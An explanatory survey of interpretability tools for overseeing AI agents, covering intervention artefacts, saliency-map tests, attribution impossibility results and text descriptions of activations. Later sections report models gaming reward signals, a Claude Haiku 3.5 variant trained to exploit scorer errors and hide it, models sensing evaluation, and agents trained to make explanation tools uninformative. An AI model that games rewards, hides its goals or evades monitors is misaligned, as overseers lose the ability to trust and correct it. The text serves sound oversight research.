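An edit can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius r, with one state r to the right of the centre and another r above it. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a state √2 r from the centre, outside the circle. They measured three common methods of editing language models and found such departures in all three.

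Some departures from the network's normal states are harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 changes nothing that follows. Other departures activate pathways that are normally inactive. The behaviour may then change exactly as the researchers predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the network usually works. An edit may also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure.

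This worry applies to both successful game studies. Editing the CoinRun agent removed one buzzsaw feature but left the network's other signs of a buzzsaw, a combination that may never occur naturally. In Sokoban, strengthening the vectors increased success up to a point and then reduced it. Bush and colleagues suggest that the activations had moved too far from their normal range. Taufeeque and colleagues add that editing one square leaves information about the old route at the other squares, so the network receives contradictory signals.

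### Edits that take another route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit can work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a latent is (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B. Later layers ignore the first number. They would respond to the second, but it is 0 for both inputs, so neither number explains why the network treats A and B differently.

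Copying only the part of A's latent that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 into B's gives (0, 1). The second number has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes. The edit used a difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which otherwise never varies. The result can therefore wrongly suggest that the network stores the difference between A and B along the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues found this in a language model, in a layer that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing to the task.

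Copying the whole latent reveals the problem, because it turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend comparing every learned edit with a copy of the whole latent. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying all of it. In the example, copying along the other diagonal gives (0, −1), so the two effects are +1 and −1 and the total is zero. A part can have more effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

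Such excesses are common in language models. In one model that judged film reviews, copying a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state. The researchers had trained this direction to make the desired answer as likely as possible. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute Makelov and colleagues' account of dormant pathways, but the comparison is useful either way.

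The edits to Sokoban agents and to the disc model are less prone to this problem. Bush and colleagues took their vectors from probes trained to read the state, and Liu and Chen took their directions from natural differences between states, so neither method selected for a large effect. As a reference, Liu and Chen also added the full 192-dimensional difference, which reproduced the future the model predicts when it observes the changed velocity. A similar reference for Sokoban would be to block the short route with a wall, record the network's state as the agent takes the long route, and copy that state into a run without the wall.

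Even an edit of the right size shows only that this change to the state is enough to change the behaviour. Removing something during ordinary play, as with the pathway cuts in π0.5, is better evidence that the network normally relies on it. The CoinRun edits and the erased path channels in Sokoban also remove something, so they are more convincing than the steering experiments alone.

### What the simulator uses and what the player uses

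In the CoinRun and Sokoban studies, researchers edited the network that chooses the agent's moves, then observed how the agent moved. Zhang measured changes in predicted frames, and in Liu and Chen's experiments no agent acted on the discs.

A Pong simulator must track the ball to predict the next frame, even if the player ignores the ball. The toy Pong player could train inside a simulator that represents the ball perfectly and still choose every move based on the opponent's paddle. Moving the ball in the simulator's latent would then change the predicted frames but not the player's next move. To test the player, an experimenter would have to show it the frames predicted with and without the edit, with the opponent's paddle in the same place in both, and compare its probabilities of moving up and down.

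## What an explanation tool should pass before overseers rely on it

Researchers can confirm an explanation of one agent's decisions by editing that agent. But overseers usually have to choose a tool before they know what might be wrong with the agent they oversee, so they need to know how often the tool is right about agents of that kind.

### Faithfulness by degrees

Under Jacovi and Goldberg's proposed graded standard, a method could have a separate grade for each model and task, or for each kind of input. A robot's attention map, for example, might get a high grade when objects are in their usual places and a low one after someone moves them. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the exact definition of these grades to later work.

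They do give rules for evaluating faithfulness. They rule out judging by eye, and they advise against comparing an explanation with what a correct solver would rely on, because a tool also has to explain the model's mistakes. A model that its developers call interpretable by design has to pass the same tests as any other.

Jacovi and Goldberg also identify assumptions behind existing tests. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way, so a method that explains two models differently when their predictions match must be unfaithful. In Pong, however, a player that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle make nearly the same moves in ordinary games. A faithful method should produce different maps for the two players, and an evaluator who looked only at ordinary games would wrongly judge it unfaithful.

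### Systems whose answer is known

Experimenters can grade a tool more directly if they already know the right answer, for instance because they planted it, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading cues in image classifiers by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images produced that class more than 85% of the time, and as "normal" if that rate stayed below 10% for every cue.

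They then made saliency maps of images with the tag and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table shows the structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | Relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Age from hand X-rays | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
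| Arthritis from knee X-rays | Relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

A test with planted flaws needs sound systems as well as flawed ones. Guided Backpropagation's maps resemble the ideal map whether or not the network relies on the tag, so without the normal networks the method would look like an excellent detector. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matches the ideal map better in the normal network than in the one that relies on the tag. Part of the similarity may come from large blank areas in both maps, so the difference in scores between the two kinds of network is more informative than either score alone.

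Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, which has no distinct object for a saliency map to highlight.

Another option is to test the tool on a complicated machine that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods, including mapping connections and disabling parts, to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip whose design is completely known. Even with perfect data, they found patterns that looked meaningful but did not show how the processor is organized. For example, disabling certain transistors stopped one game from starting but not the others, although no transistor has the job of running a particular game. An intervention can thus correctly identify a necessary part and still mislead people about its role.

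The Atari 2600 console uses a version of the same chip. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* presents two new emulators of the console that also allow gradient methods, which the original study could not use. On all 64 games tested, their memory contents and every pixel on the screen matched those of an established emulator.

A digital machine normally has no useful gradients because its values jump between whole numbers. The new emulators write each memory read as a weighted sum over all addresses, with a weight of 1 for the chosen address and 0 for the others. This sum gives the usual value and also has a gradient. When the program chooses between two branches, the emulator carries out the real choice but computes the gradient from a smooth substitute. The game runs exactly as before, but the gradients come partly from the substitute.

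In Space Invaders, the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero because the cannon's position is a whole number. A saliency map based on this gradient would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect. After the researchers replaced the position with a smooth version, the whole gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. They already knew the correct answer when they chose this remedy, so the example shows that such tests are feasible but doesn't show that a method can pass one. The paper doesn't rank explanation methods or examine a learned agent, and a method that can explain a program written by people might still fail on a trained network.

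### Where some scores can do no better than guessing

Some methods have limits that no amount of testing can remove. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores φⱼ for the features of an input x add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs X:

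Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

It is linear if, whenever the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

These properties don't determine how a model's output changes when someone changes a feature slightly. Suppose a model receives one number, currently 0.5, and the baseline is 0. With only one feature, completeness alone fixes the score at f(0.5) − f(0). The table shows four models whose outputs follow straight lines between the listed points.

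| Model | f(0) | f(0.25) | f(0.5) | f(0.75) | Score | Effect of a small increase from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | Output rises |

Models A, B and C have the same score but respond in three different ways. Model D has a score of zero, yet near 0.5 it behaves exactly like model A.

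Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist for any two local behaviours an overseer might want to tell apart. Any test based only on the scores then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting one that is absent. Both are measured on the model where the test does worst. A test with at least a 90% chance of detecting reliance on a watermark in every model that relies on it must therefore have at least a 90% chance of a false alarm on some model that ignores it. Reporting reliance at random 90% of the time would do just as well.

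The theorem has two main conditions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the overseer is asking about, as a black image usually does. The model family must also be flexible enough to bend outside that range, as ordinary ReLU networks are.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their response is the same everywhere. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient when the changes are small enough. In the table, the gradients at 0.5 are 2, −2, 0 and 2, which correctly distinguish the three responses.

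For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs and checking its output. This works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, more than 90% of cases in which changing ten pixels by up to 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features, so an overseer has to decide in advance which changes matter.

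Trained networks may not resemble the worst case in the proof, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, though, and one pixel rarely has much effect, so they provide little evidence about whether a map can identify the right object.

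The theorem applies to the Integrated Gradients scores in the CoinRun study, so a positive score for a coin doesn't by itself show that the coin raises the value estimate. The theorem doesn't apply to most maps made by blurring or covering parts of the screen, because they are not complete in this sense, but those maps may still be unreliable.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle move together, so two equally good agents could rely on different objects. A ranking that stays the same for both agents must then be wrong about at least one. Overseers should therefore repeat the test after retraining an agent, even if its score in the game hasn't changed.

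### Whether people notice the flaw

A tool can mark the right place and still not help an overseer who doesn't recognize the problem. The students who watched the Breakout agents had a relatively easy task, because one agent in each pair was flawed. An overseer normally has a single agent, which may be sound.

Adebayo and colleagues tested a situation closer to this. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible misleading cues. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: a saliency map from SmoothGrad, a TCAV measure of how sensitive the prediction is to a concept defined with examples, or the training images that most influenced the prediction.

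The table gives the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, flawed model | Warning, normal model | Warning, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, because participants did not clearly reject the flawed model. Clear rejection is the right standard when deciding whether to approve a model, but the explanations did have some effect. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating was one point lower for the flawed model than for the normal one, while with predictions alone it was 4 for both. Showing influential training images seems to have made participants equally doubtful about both models.

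Even after a warning, only the TCAV group gave the flawed model a median rating below the middle of the scale. TCAV can test for a cue only if someone has already thought of it and collected examples, so it is better suited to checking a suspicion than to finding an unexpected flaw.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a common score for comparing different kinds of explanation. But a score can reflect a difference between explanations that a person would overlook, so a tool for human overseers also needs a test with people who don't know what the flaw is.

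### Descriptions of a language model's internal activity

Researchers can decode the activations of one language model, the target, into text by passing them to another, the decoder. A fluent description, like a sharp decoded image, may not reflect what the activations contain, because the decoder can add details it learned in training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that is processing a prompt. LIT trains the decoder to answer questions about activations. In a typical test, the target model reads about a country and the decoder must name the country's currency. Li and colleagues compared both methods with a model that received the original text and the question but no activations.

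| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The decoders did no better on average than the model that saw only the text, so their correct answers are not evidence that they revealed anything about the target beyond its input.

To separate the target model's knowledge from the decoder's, the researchers trained the target on biographies of invented people that included their favourite foods, games and so on. Decoders that had not seen the biographies answered none of the questions correctly. This could mean that the decoders can't read the target's knowledge, or that the activations they received didn't contain it.

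The reverse experiment gives clearer evidence. When the decoder had information about the invented people but the target did not, LIT was still right 27% of the time on average and Patchscopes 37%. When both had it, the figures were 24% and 35%. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these successes could be luck, but the decoders did just as well when the target lacked the information.

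Li and colleagues suggest building tests from questions that the decoder and the target model answer differently. If the decoder switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, that answer probably comes from the activations. Like the capacity controls for image decoders, this test measures what the decoder contributes by itself. The study covered small models and mainly question answering, so its results don't establish how well larger decoders work.

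### Checking the text by turning it back into activations

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, add a second model to the process. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction. If h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, they measure success by

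1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

This is the same kind of comparison as between LePlanner's decoded frames and the mean image. The systems reached values between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variation. If a description doesn't mention a thought, an overseer can't assume the thought was absent. The training also rewards descriptions for capturing large variations in the activation, even if the target doesn't use them.

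False details remain common. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly the same during training. General themes were more often correct than specific details, and so were claims that recurred across neighbouring words. Researchers can check these claims by comparing the description with the input, but they can't check a claim about what the model suspects or intends in the same way.

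Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used interventions to test such claims. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would be rewarded. It almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the tool's description so that even numbers were penalized, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. This made odd answers much more common than a random change did, which is good evidence that the description had captured something that affected the answer. In another experiment, they tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked only about half the time.

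The researchers also tested whether the descriptions could reveal that a model suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool flagged more than 5% of the responses, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote down such a suspicion. The tool flagged more responses when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and fewer when they weakened it. But in an evaluation involving blackmail, the model wrote down its suspicion in more responses than the tool flagged. The researchers had sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each long response, which probably explains the misses.

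The most realistic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. AI auditors with the tool could identify the root cause of the behavior without seeing the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen auditors do this with earlier tools. However, the model that wrote the descriptions began as a copy of the model being audited, so its descriptions of the hidden goal may have come partly from what it had already learned rather than from the activations. Such descriptions still help an auditor find out what the audited model has learned, but they are weaker evidence of what caused a particular answer.

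Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on explanation tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring their written reasoning less dependable. Lindsey cautions that the translation tools are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

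### Suggesting a hypothesis and certifying an agent

A tool can be useful for forming hypotheses even if many of its suggestions are wrong, as long as they are easy to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The decoded descriptions contained "Russian" long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Those examples are the evidence for the finding, so it would hold even if the descriptions had been unfaithful. Atrey and colleagues had this kind of use in mind when they called saliency maps exploratory.

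*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows how to make such suggestions testable. Jedryszek and Crook had a language model describe features from a network that predicts protein structures, then turned each description into a prediction about known proteins. All 17 descriptions named the right kind of amino acid, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about its biological context held up. They point out that even a correct description doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

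Certification is harder because the overseer relies on the tool when it finds nothing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents have a serious flaw, and a tool detects 90% of flawed agents but also flags 10% of sound ones. It flags 108 agents, of which only 9 are flawed. That error rate is acceptable for choosing which agents to investigate. Of the 892 agents it clears, 1 is flawed, so the chance that a cleared agent has a serious flaw is about 0.1%, down from 1% before the test.

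If the tool detects 90% of planted flaws but only 20% of natural ones, it misses 8 of the 10 flawed agents, and the risk among the agents it clears is 0.9%, almost the same as before. The detection rate on planted flaws is useful for certification only if those flaws resemble the ones that might occur in practice. Experimenters also need about 300 independent examples without a miss to be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 1% of a given kind of flaw.

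Randomization tests can rule out some unsuitable tools beforehand, but neither they nor user ratings provide these rates. To certify a tool, experimenters have to state in advance what its output implies about the agent's behaviour, then change the situation and check whether the agent behaves that way. They need to include unfamiliar situations, since π0.5's shortcut had almost no effect while the objects were in their usual places. The results also apply only to agents developed in a similar way to those tested, because a model trained against an explanation tool can learn to make the tool's output uninformative.

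A monitor can be worth using without giving a faithful explanation if it catches enough problems and raises few enough false alarms. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a related shift from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific problems and measuring progress empirically. But an overseer who has to repair the agent needs a faithful explanation too. In π0.5, for example, strengthening the whole instruction made some failures worse because it also strengthened the shortcut.

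The law largely leaves open what standard an explanation tool must meet. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, but the article sets no accuracy threshold for those tools. Overseers must also be able to override or stop the system, and must remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.
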